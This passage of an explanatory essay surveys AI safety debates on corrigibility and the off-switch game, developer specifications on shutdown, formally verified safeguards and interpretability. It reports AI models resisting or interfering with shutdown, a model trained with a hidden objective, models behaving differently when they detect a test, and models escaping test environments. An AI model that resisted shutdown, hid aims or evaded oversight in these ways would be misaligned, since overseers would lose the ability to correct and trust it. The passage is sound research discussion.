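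Soares and colleagues had already considered uncertainty about goals and found it insufficient. They imagined designers who tell an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction and leave it to learn what satisfies them. The agent would investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, that the two groups assumed different things about what an agent can learn. The agent that Soares and colleagues analysed could gain no more information about its utility function, so it could learn nothing from a stop order.

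### Carey's objection

Carey (2017) objected in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that the robot stops deferring to humans if programmers make a mistake in its model of human preferences. The off-switch game is part of a broader theory called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), whose models researchers also call assistance games.

Suppose a programmer gets a sign wrong in the example above, so that the robot counts the −20 outcome as +20. The robot then expects 12 from acting and only 12 × (1 − *p*) from waiting, because it interprets every stop order as a human error. By its own calculation, it has the strongest reason to ignore the switch when the person most needs it.

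In Carey's example, a robot has a 10% chance of having a sign error, and in half of those cases the error makes the person lose 50 units whatever orders they give. The best possible result is a gain of 2 units, so on average the person loses by using the robot. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot ignores it. If engineers hard-code obedience instead, the person can order a safe action and switch off any robot that disobeys, which yields an average gain of 0.9 units. But a faulty robot will avoid the situations in which the switch works if it can.

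Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on as few assumptions as possible. He wants a shutdown module that is small enough for engineers to verify and that works even if the rest of the system contains large errors.

Hadfield-Menell's later work partly supports this. On AXRP he described a study of repeated off-switch games in which the robot's model left out features that mattered to the person. A robot that calculated when to defer could then become confidently wrong, and might disobey even in the first round. Adding irrelevant features to the model did little harm. He therefore favours letting a robot calculate when to defer if its designers have probably identified what matters, as with a self-driving car. If they are less sure, he favours having it simply obey, at least for a long initial period.

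A robot could also check its own model by obeying for a trial period, then continuing to obey if it predicted the person's orders badly. Carey's counterexample is a robot that cannot tell a good action from a bad one and always performs the bad one. It passes the check because it predicts every order correctly according to its own description of the actions. If shutting down were the good action, the robot would never shut down.

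This is a serious problem for the off-switch game as a safeguard, since people want an off switch mainly in case designers are wrong about how well they have done. But Carey's module isn't a complete solution either, because the rest of the system must have no incentive to remove it, and utility indifference failed to solve that problem. His examples also show that such errors can be disastrous, but not how often designers would make them.

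### When the agent has no more questions

Even with a correct model, a robot might learn what it needs without asking a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted that a robot with another source of information might disable its off switch, learn the answer and then decide. In the example, suppose the robot could discover *U* for itself, but doing so reduced its payoff by 1 unit. Its expected payoff would be 7, slightly more than the 6.8 it expects from waiting for a person who errs 10% of the time.

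Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) call this the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates it with an AI that has wrongly concluded that people want a universe full of paperclips and is unsure only about the colour. Once it learns which colour people like best, it has no further reason to listen to them. The article also records an exchange between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper.

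Russell replied that this AI must have started out certain that people wanted paperclips. Under Bayes' rule, a possibility that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. An AI that began with a broad range of possibilities would act cautiously and ask permission. Russell argued that even if its designers had excluded the exact truth but allowed something 0.1% different, people would get at least 99.9% of what they could have had, probably far more than they would achieve unaided.

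Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops asking when it no longer expects the answers to be worth the trouble of asking, which can happen long before it is certain. It can foresee that point and will protect itself in advance. He also expects that any rule people currently know how to write for learning human preferences would end up far from what people value. Even with a perfect rule, people still couldn't stop the AI, although they wouldn't need to.

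Both views therefore depend on whether an AI could end up with a badly wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct. Russell's 99.9% figure depends on small errors causing small losses. Hadfield-Menell's view is between the two. He told the AXRP podcast that an AI that had truly resolved its uncertainty would not need an off switch, but that it is probably a mistake to build systems that become perfectly rational maximisers in the limit.

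### Does rough corrigibility correct itself?

Christiano took a more hopeful view in an essay also called *Corrigibility* (2017). His agent tries to satisfy its overseer's short-term preferences, which include staying informed and remaining in control. It would shut down when ordered "because that's what the overseer prefers", without a carefully balanced reward and even if the order gave it no new information. He thinks such preferences are easy to predict, because it doesn't take a detailed theory of someone's values to know that they want a robot to stop when they press "off".

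Like Carey, he thinks obedience is fragile if it depends on an AI's estimate of people's long-term values. A slight error in that estimate could turn the AI and its overseer into adversaries.

Christiano's main claim is that corrigibility has a "broad basin of attraction". An agent that understands its overseer's wishes only roughly would still know that the overseer wants it to understand them better, so it would help correct its own errors. If it designed a successor, it would try to build one that serves the overseer better than it does. Developers would then only need to get close enough for this process to start. Christiano compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than on a balance beam, but he accepts that some small errors could still throw a system off course.

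In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons to expect catastrophe, Yudkowsky calls corrigibility "anti-natural" to consequentialist reasoning, which means choosing actions by their outcomes. Whenever the system makes plans, it can work out again that being switched off would get in the way of its goal, and its habit of deferring has to withstand that argument each time.

In a 2018 comment exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky compared this to building a superintelligence that believes 51 is a prime number. The belief takes only a few words to state. But 51 is 3 × 17, so the machine would have to keep the belief while arithmetic contradicted it, never learn to work around it, and preserve it each time it improved its own thinking. He thought such a mind might be possible, but that people would be very unlikely to get one by training on examples of how someone would behave if 51 were prime.

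The two men agree on a good deal. Both suspect that corrigibility has a fairly simple core, simpler than the whole of human values. Christiano gave about even odds that there is a clean concept people can state in advance. He also accepted that a system that learns corrigibility from training might fail in unfamiliar situations.

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about what happens to deference as a system becomes more capable. Yudkowsky worries that an AI that seemed corrigible when weaker than people would find reasons against deferring as it became more intelligent, reconsider the principle, and behave in extreme ways. Christiano's *Corrigibility* rejects the assumption that deference would be a principle for the system to reconsider. He expects deference to influence how the system reasons, so that greater ability would help a nearly corrigible system find its remaining faults.

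Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about training. Yudkowsky expects a system trained to behave a certain way to do so in most cases, but with strange exceptions that a powerful system will find as it searches for good plans. Christiano replied that developers need a system that never fails catastrophically, not one that matches the intended behavior exactly. This leaves room for a wide safety margin, and developers can keep training the system on the new situations it meets. He thought there was more than a one-in-three chance that solutions to alignment would keep working as AI improves, and believed Yudkowsky was more than 90% confident that they would not. Even if he conceded this point completely, he would hope for institutions that could keep repairing the methods, and would still be far from MIRI's position.

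Neither argument is complete. Christiano explains why an agent that is mistaken about what its overseer wants would help correct the mistake, but his argument is less convincing for an agent that has stopped caring what its overseer wants, because that agent has no reason to repair the fault. Yudkowsky's argument shows that deference conflicts with the pursuit of outcomes, but not that training will produce systems that judge everything by outcomes. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, places much of his hope in motives about actions themselves, such as an unwillingness to take part in a revolt whatever the results. People have such motives, though no one knows how well they would last in a far more capable mind.

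In 2025 the nonprofit Palisade Research told OpenAI's o3 to allow itself to be shut down while it solved maths problems, but the model interfered with the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that the interference stopped in their tests once the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority, although Palisade later reported that some models still interfered after clearer instructions. Christiano's side can point out that the fault appeared early, in a system too weak to do much damage, and Yudkowsky's side can reply that a model trained to finish tasks had already begun to treat shutdown as an obstacle. These results do little to settle whether models would still defer to humans if they became much more capable.

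### Designs that drop an old assumption

Researchers have recently used formal methods to look for ways around the difficulties that Soares and colleagues found. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that agents with a few ordinary-looking properties will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of the shutdown button, even when they must sacrifice something to do so. More patient agents, which give more weight to the distant future, will sacrifice more.

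One of these properties is *completeness*, which means that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Thornley proposes an agent without this property, which has preferences only between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time. It doesn't prefer a short run to a long one or the reverse, but it isn't indifferent between them either. Someone who is exactly indifferent between two jobs will choose the one that pays a dollar more, while someone who can't rank a career in law against one in music won't be swayed by a dollar.

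In 2025 Thornley showed that, given some further conditions, such an agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how its actions change the chance of a long or short run. Suppose an agent produces 1 unit if it runs for one day and 10 if it runs for ten, and there is a 50% chance that someone will press its shutdown button after the first day. Blocking the button uses up 1 unit and cuts that chance to 1%. An ordinary agent expects 5.5 units if it leaves the button alone and 0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × 9, or 8.91, if it blocks it. Thornley's agent gives fixed weights to the two lengths. If both weights are one half, leaving the button alone is still worth 5.5, but blocking it is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 9, or 4.5. The agent leaves the button alone because blocking it uses up a unit without changing the weights.

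Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents in small grid worlds with a reward that falls if an agent keeps choosing runs of the same length. The agents learned to vary the length of their runs and to pursue their goal effectively in each run. Success in a grid world is weak evidence about systems that can plan for years, but it shows that engineers can train for this property and measure it.

Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, instead keeps several goals separate and ranks them. In his 2025 design, deferring to people comes first, followed by preserving their access to the off switch, telling the truth, avoiding large side effects and, last, doing the task. He sets the goals' weights far enough apart that no gain on a lower goal can make up for a loss on a higher one. For example, if the agent loses at least 10 points for disobeying and can never gain more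 than 1 from the task, it will not disobey for the sake of the task.

Nayebi proved that this agent defers in an off-switch game where the person and the AI each see only part of the situation. This matters because an AI with private information may have good reason to expect even a perfectly rational person to choose wrongly. He extended the result to agents that act over many steps and create other agents, and proved a limit on the chance of a violation when an agent has learned its goals slightly wrong. The limit depends on the average size of the errors, so a capable planner might still find the rare cases in which its measure of deference is badly wrong, much as Yudkowsky fears. Nayebi also proved that no general procedure can determine whether an agent modified by an attacker will ever violate corrigibility, although people can check this over a limited period.

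These designs may be easier to combine than the older ones. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models shutdown as a special case of an assistance game, in which the robot can block its own shutdown or cause it. Non-Archimedean utilities describe rankings like Nayebi's, in which no amount of one good makes up for the loss of another. If the title is right, a safe agent needs such a ranking, the uncertainty that Hadfield-Menell proposed, and preferences with gaps like Thornley's.

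### How two companies write it down

Developers of large language models describe how a model should respond to correction and then train it to behave that way, rather than relying on these proofs. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, and OpenAI has revised its Model Spec several times since 2024.

Anthropic wants Claude, for now, to rank support for legitimate human oversight above its broader ethical judgment. Claude may object to an instruction and refuse to take part in something it considers seriously wrong, but it should not lie, sabotage work, or resist shutdown or retraining. If Anthropic orders Claude to stop through its official processes, Claude should stop and express any disagreement openly. This is the looser of the two criteria in the server agent example.

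Anthropic doesn't want Claude's acceptance of correction and shutdown to depend on doubts about its own judgment. In the off-switch game, by contrast, a robot that is confident enough in its own view will overrule people. Under the constitution, a model that was 99% sure it knew better should still stop. If a thief steals the model, Claude should stop helping but still not resist shutdown or retraining.

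The chain of command in OpenAI's Model Spec places the company's rules above a developer's instructions, and the developer's above a user's. Under the versions from late 2025, a model may pursue only goals that follow from these instructions. OpenAI specifically rules out self-preservation, avoiding shutdown and gathering resources as goals in themselves. An agent working on its own should have an agreed scope that includes a point at which it stops unless someone renews its permission.

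OpenAI tries to leave the model without goals of its own that might conflict with an order to stop, while Anthropic gives the model values and ranks oversight above them. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, would make corrigibility an AI's only goal. He argues in an interview with Robert Wiblin that an AI that also wants to make the world good has a reason to resist shutdown whenever it thinks it could do more good by continuing to run. Harms agrees with Christiano that a nearly corrigible AI might help people improve it, but doubts that training on people's immediate preferences will produce one.

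On this view, Claude's values are a weakness. Anthropic regards them as insurance, because a model that cared about people might still treat them decently if its training to accept oversight failed. Both arguments are reasonable, and which is stronger depends on whether values or obedience would be more likely to survive if training failed. Harms told Wiblin that essentially no empirical work had tested his proposal, so the two approaches can't yet be compared fairly.

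### What kind of disagreement is each one?

The dispute between Hadfield-Menell's group and Soares's group is partly about what "corrigible" means. Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it accepts correction even when its designers have specified its goals wrongly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues want it to accept correction when the person is likely to know better. Even if both groups stopped using the word, they could still disagree about whether a machine should obey a stop order that it has good reason to think is a mistake. That disagreement is about values, because obedience sometimes sacrifices a good result to protect against a bad design, and people who accept the same probabilities may weigh the two differently.

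The tests for the five sources of disagreement give these results for the others:

| Dispute | Main source | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Carey and Hadfield-Menell on uncertain robots | Forecasts | Both accept the mathematics. They differ over how often designers will leave out or misstate something important. |
| Russell and Yudkowsky on learned preferences | Forecasts | They would have much less to argue about if they knew how wrong a learned model of human preferences could remain. |
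| Christiano and Yudkowsky on the broad basin | Forecasts and standards of evidence | They expect deference to fare differently as ability grows. Christiano also learns more from the behaviour of weaker systems. |
| Harms, Anthropic and OpenAI on giving an AI values | Forecasts and values | They differ over which training will hold up, and over how far an AI should refuse its developer's orders. |

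Commercial interests matter most to the question of who should be able to shut an AI down. Anthropic and OpenAI each give themselves the final say over how their models behave. Anthropic says this is because current laws and norms make it responsible for Claude, and it claims no special wisdom. Commercial interest doesn't explain why people want developers to be able to shut an AI down, since Yudkowsky wants this too and sells no models. But it could influence whether a company thinks a regulator or a court should also have that power.

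## Can safety be proved, or read from a model's internals?

A developer who has trained a model to accept shutdown cannot establish with any finite number of tests that the training worked. Two research programmes seek stronger assurance. One tries to prove mathematically that a system will stay within safe limits, and the other tries to work out what a model is doing from its internal computations. Researchers disagree sharply about both. In the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, responses varied most on verifiable architectures and the tracing of features and circuits.

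### What a safety proof consists of

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) make the case for proof in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They point out that testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users got round its safeguards within a day. They argue that developers of powerful AI should meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power plants.

Their approach has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* checks a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a written specification. It usually concerns a program's own behaviour, but Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend it to the program's effects on the world.

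Suppose an AI system controls the valve that fills a 100-unit water tank. According to the world model, the valve lets in an amount *u* of between 0 and 5 units each minute, people draw off an amount *d* that is never negative, and nothing else changes the level. After a minute, a level of *h* therefore becomes *h* + *u* − *d*. The specification is that the level never exceeds 100. A small program, the *gatekeeper*, sits between the AI and the valve. It passes on the AI's command only if *h* + *u* is at most 100 and otherwise keeps the valve shut.

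If the gatekeeper allows the command, the new level is at most *h* + *u*, which is at most 100. If it blocks the command, the level cannot rise. So a tank that starts at or below 100 stays there. This proof doesn't depend on how the AI chooses its commands, so it holds even for a network that nobody understands and whose commands are chosen to cause a flood.

The proof doesn't hold if rain comes in through a broken roof, because the world model doesn't include rain. The AI could also keep the valve shut until the town runs out of water, since the specification doesn't rule out an empty tank. And the proof doesn't stop the AI from persuading an engineer to remove the gatekeeper.

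Engineers can close some of these gaps by assuming less. If the level sensor may be wrong by up to 2 units, they can set the gatekeeper to allow a command only when the reading plus *u* is at most 98. The model then needs a limit on the error but not its exact size. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people the same way. Nobody can predict exactly what a person will do, so the model would specify a range of possible behaviour, and the proof would have to cover all of it.

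They also allow for mistakes in the model. If the model is wrong at any given step with probability at most ε, a property proved for *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. For the tank, a one-in-a-million chance of error each minute gives 99.86% confidence over a day but only 59% over a year.

### Can anyone describe the world well enough?

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software of the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Their proof ruled out certain faults in the program, but it didn't cover the descent or a defective transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis cited by Dickson puts software at roughly 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software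 would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

Safety is even harder to prove in biology. Dalrymple and colleagues list DNA synthesis machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens among the easier early applications. But Dickson argues that the only way to predict precisely what a new virus will do is to simulate it in a human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Nobody could gather the starting data for such a simulation either. Google researchers spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, and the work produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

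Nora Ammann, a co-author of the original paper, answers in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that safety requires a correct limit, not an exact prediction. For example, to show that a virus cannot infect people, researchers could check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair would let the virus in, it is harmless. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies because it errs on the safe side.

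Steve Omohundro, another co-author, gave a simpler answer in the discussion below Ammann's post. A safety board would list the sequences it considers harmless, and the proof would only have to show that the machine makes nothing else.

With Omohundro's list, the proof no longer has to cover biology, only software and tamper-resistant equipment, which engineers understand much better. But the board would have to examine every new sequence, and many researchers want to make new ones. Ammann's check could handle those automatically if scientists could model the proteins reliably. It would still miss other routes to harm, such as using the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert dangerous DNA directly into a cell, which Dickson also mentions.

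Dickson also asks how a buyer would know that a machine matches the one described in the proof, since it could have a hidden backdoor or a manufacturing defect. Ammann would use cryptography to tie each proof to a particular system, but accepts that buyers would then need hardware they could trust.

### What counts as a guarantee

Part of this dispute is about what the programme's advocates mean. Dickson takes them to be promising a failure rate of zero, and says their claims would be much more reasonable if they wanted only rough estimates. Martinez Suñe replies that the approach doesn't need a rate of zero, because a specification can set an acceptable probability of harm. The definition in the original paper supports this reply, because an upper limit on the probability of failure is enough to meet it.

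Both sides use bridges as an example, and their disagreement about bridges is probably only over the word "guarantee". Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. Dickson says that structural engineers produce estimates, not guarantees.

They would still disagree about whether anyone can calculate a useful limit on the harm from an AI that deals with people. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic and attended the workshop where the paper was developed, doubts that anyone can. In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds called the programme "vaporware" and asked for a working demonstration. A limit can be true but useless. If the tank's sensor might be wrong by 60 units, a safe gatekeeper would have to stop filling at a reading of 40. If people's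 knowledge of human psychology is that poor, a safe gatekeeper might have to stop the AI from saying anything to people.

Ammann accepts that the approach doesn't suit chatbots and recommends it for electricity grids, supply chains and similar systems that scientists understand well. Some AI systems might be too manipulative for people to talk to safely. For these, Ammann suggests accepting an answer only if it comes with a proof that it is the only correct one. The AI could then choose only whether to give the answer, which conveys at most one bit of information and leaves no room for a hidden message. A commenter asked what share of economically valuable work has answers like that. The share is probably small, because most programs and plans could take many acceptable forms. Ammann would also consider allowing a limited choice of answers.

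Hatfield-Dodds also complains that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of advanced AI in general to argue that it is important. This is a serious weakness, because a company that makes money from a general-purpose assistant is unlikely to replace it with a grid controller, however safe the controller is.

### What cheap proofs change

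When Dalrymple and colleagues published their paper, writing a proof that a computer could check was slow, expensive work for specialists. According to a 2005 estimate, converting one page of an undergraduate mathematics textbook took 40 hours. Cook (2026) assumed in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that a page of research takes 20 times as long. At that rate, converting OpenAI's 166-page paper on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, would have taken 132,800 hours of human work. OpenAI verified its proof in 17 hours using Lean, a programming language for checking proofs.

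Cook describes this as a fall in cost of four orders of magnitude, but Cook compares hours of labour with hours of elapsed time. One of Cook's readers estimated that the computing cost $1–2 million, which would pay for about 10,000 hours of a mathematician's time. That would make the saving about thirteenfold.

Smaller verification jobs cost far less. Taylor (2026) reports in *Lean for the working mathematician* that mathematicians can now verify their own papers with a subscription to a leading AI model. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers of new results. Its models spent an average of three hours on each result, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of the papers came with Lean code. A sign error has since led to the retraction of three papers, none of which had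 Lean code.

AI has also become better at writing software with proofs attached. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) reported that models produced verified code in 82% of attempts in the language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. On a related task, in which AI verifies programs automatically, the success rate rose from 68% to 96% in a year. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) forecast that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026), by the creator of Lean, argues that verification will no longer take extra work once AI can write verified software as easily as any other kind.

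None of this shows that a specification is right. If an engineer types 1,000 as the limit for a tank that holds 100, the verifier will accept a valid proof that the level never exceeds 1,000. In mathematics, people can often catch such a mistake because the statement is much shorter than its proof. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) uses Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. Few people could check the proof, but the theorem fits in a sentence: if *n* is a whole number greater than 2, no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ*. Even so, Xena recommends several tests before anyone relies on AI-written Lean code. Nobody has stated "the system does not harm people" as briefly and exactly as Fermat's theorem.

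Some specifications are easy to write because there is an original to compare with, but no such original exists for the good behaviour of a new kind of AI. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes a system that translates verified material from another proof language into Lean. By the company's own figures, it does this 350 times faster than people could verify the material. Because each translation has to match its original, people can define once how to generate the specifications and use that definition for any number of files. Dalrymple and colleagues propose something similar for translating old programs into safer languages.

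Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but thought that only superhuman AI would help much with models and specifications, and that this would be too late. The forecast about proofs was right, but the one about models and specifications is still open. Ammann expected AI assistants to help people write specifications by suggesting difficult cases, and it is easier to try out successive versions of a specification when proofs take little effort.

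The most relevant test is Safeguarded AI, a programme at the British government research agency ARIA. Dalrymple designed it in 2024 to show that powerful AI could work through gatekeepers in the physical economy. Dalrymple explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that by November 2025 general-purpose models were improving so quickly that funding specialised ones no longer made sense. The agency moved £18 million into tools for writing and checking proofs. In the programme's May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now focuses first on cybersecurity, and Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions that people have to audit.

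This is a partial retreat towards software, where Dickson had always thought proofs worked. ARIA, however, attributes the change to the pace of AI and the state of diplomacy, and still plans to return to physical systems. Verified software can resist determined attackers. An earlier American military programme installed it on a helicopter, where it withstood experts' attempts to break in. Hatfield-Dodds also favours such work, but says in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that it is no substitute for work on AI safety. The distinction between the two is less clear now that models have broken out of test environments, because verified software could close some of the ways out.

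Supporters and critics therefore agree that verified software is valuable and that every proof depends on its assumptions. They disagree about whether people can write world models and specifications that cover the dangers of general-purpose AI. If proofs came to take almost no effort and engineers still used them only for software, supporters should conclude that the effort of proving things was never the main obstacle. Critics should reconsider if a team published a limit on the failures of an AI-controlled physical system and the system then stayed within that limit for years, including under attack.

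Hatfield-Dodds has bet one of the paper's co-authors $10,000 against $1,000 on a small version of this question. Hatfield-Dodds wins if, by the end of 2026, nobody has designed a mechanical lock with a proof that it cannot be picked and made at least three of them. If somebody has, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick it.

### What researchers look for inside a network

A gatekeeper can work without anyone knowing what the AI behind it is computing. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* study a network's internal computations to explain its behaviour. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi require such explanations to be causal, meaning that they identify the internal steps that produce a behaviour, and falsifiable, meaning that they make predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

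As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called *activations*. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, because the network represents far more concepts than the list has numbers. Researchers therefore look for *features*, which are patterns across many numbers that correspond to one concept. They also look for *circuits*, which are groups of features that carry out a computation together.

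One way to find features is to train a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to rewrite each list of activations *x* as a sum of fixed patterns *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on, with strengths *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on that are never negative. Training makes this quantity as small as possible:

‖*x* − Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises using many patterns at once, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Researchers then read the passages where a pattern is strongest and guess what it represents.

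They test the guess by intervening. In 2025 Anthropic researchers asked a Claude model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found features that seemed to represent Texas as an intermediate step towards the answer, "Austin". If the explanation was right, replacing those features with the ones for California should change the answer to "Sacramento", and it did. A model that had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin would not have changed its answer.

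An intervention of this kind shows that the features matter in that case, but not that the model has no other way to reach the answer or that the explanation applies to other questions. The researchers said their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes confirming that an explanation is correct as an unsolved problem.

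### A brain scan for AI, or a misguided quest

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for speeding up research on reading models' internals. A model that deceives people may give no sign of it in its answers, so Amodei wanted something like a medical scan that would reveal dangerous tendencies directly. Anthropic aimed to detect most problems reliably this way by 2027. Amodei thought a full scan might take five to ten years to develop, but that extremely powerful AI could arrive by 2026 or 2027, and called it basically unacceptable for humanity to know nothing about how such systems work.

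Anthropic had already found more than 30 million features in one of its models, though Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts. In a blind test, the company's researchers had also trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that succeeded could examine the model's internals and training data, while the fourth could only talk to the model.

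The result is encouraging, but weak evidence for interpretability in particular. The successful teams also searched the training data and studied the model's behaviour. Even if access made no difference and three of the four teams were bound to succeed, there would be a one-in-four chance that the team with the least access was the one that failed.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott of the Center for AI Safety reject the approach in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argue that years of work have produced little insight into how AI systems behave because its basic assumption is wrong. Large networks are complex systems, like the weather or a brain, which people don't usually understand by tracing every part. A model can take up a terabyte, and there may be no explanation of it that is both faithful and short enough for a person to grasp. Hendrycks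 and Hiscott would rather study broad patterns of activity that correspond to properties such as honesty, and learn to control those.

Some measurements support them. In 2024 OpenAI researchers trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. When they replaced the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, performance fell to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power. The features had missed important information that the model used. This is a bigger problem for detecting deception than for studying grammar, because a scan that misses much of what a model is doing cannot show that the model is honest.

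In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The team had used them to detect harmful requests, including ones unlike those in the training data, and found that they did worse than a *linear probe*, a much simpler tool. A probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds the results into a single score, such as how likely a request is to be harmful.

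### DeepMind's pragmatic turn

Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, once hoped for a nearly full understanding of these models. In *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he says this "hasn't really panned out" and that interpretability will not provide the robust guarantees some people want from it. The interviewer, Wiblin, describes the most ambitious version of the field as "probably dead".

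In late 2025, the team explained its new direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Its researchers now start from a practical safety problem and choose a *proxy task*, a measurable exercise on today's models that stands in for the problem. They try the simplest methods first, such as asking the model, reading its written reasoning or using a probe, and develop new techniques only when those fail.

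Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, describes a case from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet sometimes recognised that it was being tested, so it might have behaved well because of the test. Researchers can check this with a technique called *steering*. They find the pattern of activations that distinguishes obvious tests from ordinary situations, subtract it while the model runs, and see whether the model behaves worse. Nanda reports that simple steering worked better in this case than more complex methods. The same experiment would help testers check whether the server agent obeys stop orders only when it is being tested.

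Some researchers think the team has given up too much. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticises the plan to keep tools such as probes and steering but judge them by whether they improve a chosen measure of safety. A tool can improve the measure without anyone learning why, and may then fail in a new situation. A commenter on DeepMind's post objects that nobody can plan the most important breakthroughs around their eventual uses, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world.

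The simpler tools do have trouble with new situations. In a pilot experiment on a small Google model, *Stop Demanding Mechanistic Understanding of AI That We Have Never Achieved* compared a linear probe with predictions from the model's outward behaviour. On unfamiliar data, the probe's Brier score (the average squared error of its probabilities, where lower is better) was 0.501, no better than chance, while the behavioural method scored 0.104. One small pilot can't settle much, but this result counts against looking inside the model at all and doesn't support the more ambitious approach.

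DeepMind researchers met a similar problem in work they published in January 2026. Probes that detected misuse in short inputs became unreliable in long ones. The researchers designed new probes that coped better, and Google now uses probes of this kind to detect misuse of Gemini. But these probes detect a known kind of misuse, which is far easier than finding an aim that nobody suspected. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of only 30 to 60 people work full-time on pragmatic interpretability.

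### What would change minds about interpretability

Current tools cannot certify that a model is free of deception, but Amodei, Nanda and Hendrycks all think evidence from inside a model can be useful. They disagree about whether a network's important computations break down into parts that people can understand, and whether researchers can find those parts before AI becomes too dangerous. Nanda and Amodei also differ over how much understanding is enough. An unreliable scan can help a company catch more faults when used alongside other tests, but it cannot prove that a model is safe.

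A larger version of Anthropic's blind test would provide better evidence. Researchers could prepare a hundred models, half of them with hidden aims, and give them to teams with the same time and training data. Only some teams would have tools for examining a model's internals. If those teams found no more hidden aims than the other teams and raised as many false alarms, supporters of interpretability should lose confidence, particularly if the result held as models became more capable. If they did much better, even with aims that arose by accident in training, Hendrycks and Hiscott would have good reason to reconsider. Accidental aims may be harder to find than those planted deliberately.

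Interpretability could also supply what a proof needs. In another talk called *Provably Safe AI*, the speaker described a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool extracted its method as a short Python program, and the researchers then proved that the program adds any numbers correctly, including ones the network had never seen. Tegmark conjectures that as networks become more intelligent, people will be able to extract a larger share of what they know. Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument implies the opposite, since most of what a language model does may have no short program behind it. Researchers could test this by trying to extract harder and harder skills and recording how long each program must be to match the network.

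## What measure should decide when to slow AI development?

People who want to slow AI development until safeguards catch up have to decide what would show that it is time to slow down. In late 2026, leading scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic, who had signed the same appeal that summer, publicly disagreed about which measurement to use.

### From a shared appeal to a public disagreement

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer; and Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and the signatories wrote that the world lacks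 the tools to slow down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

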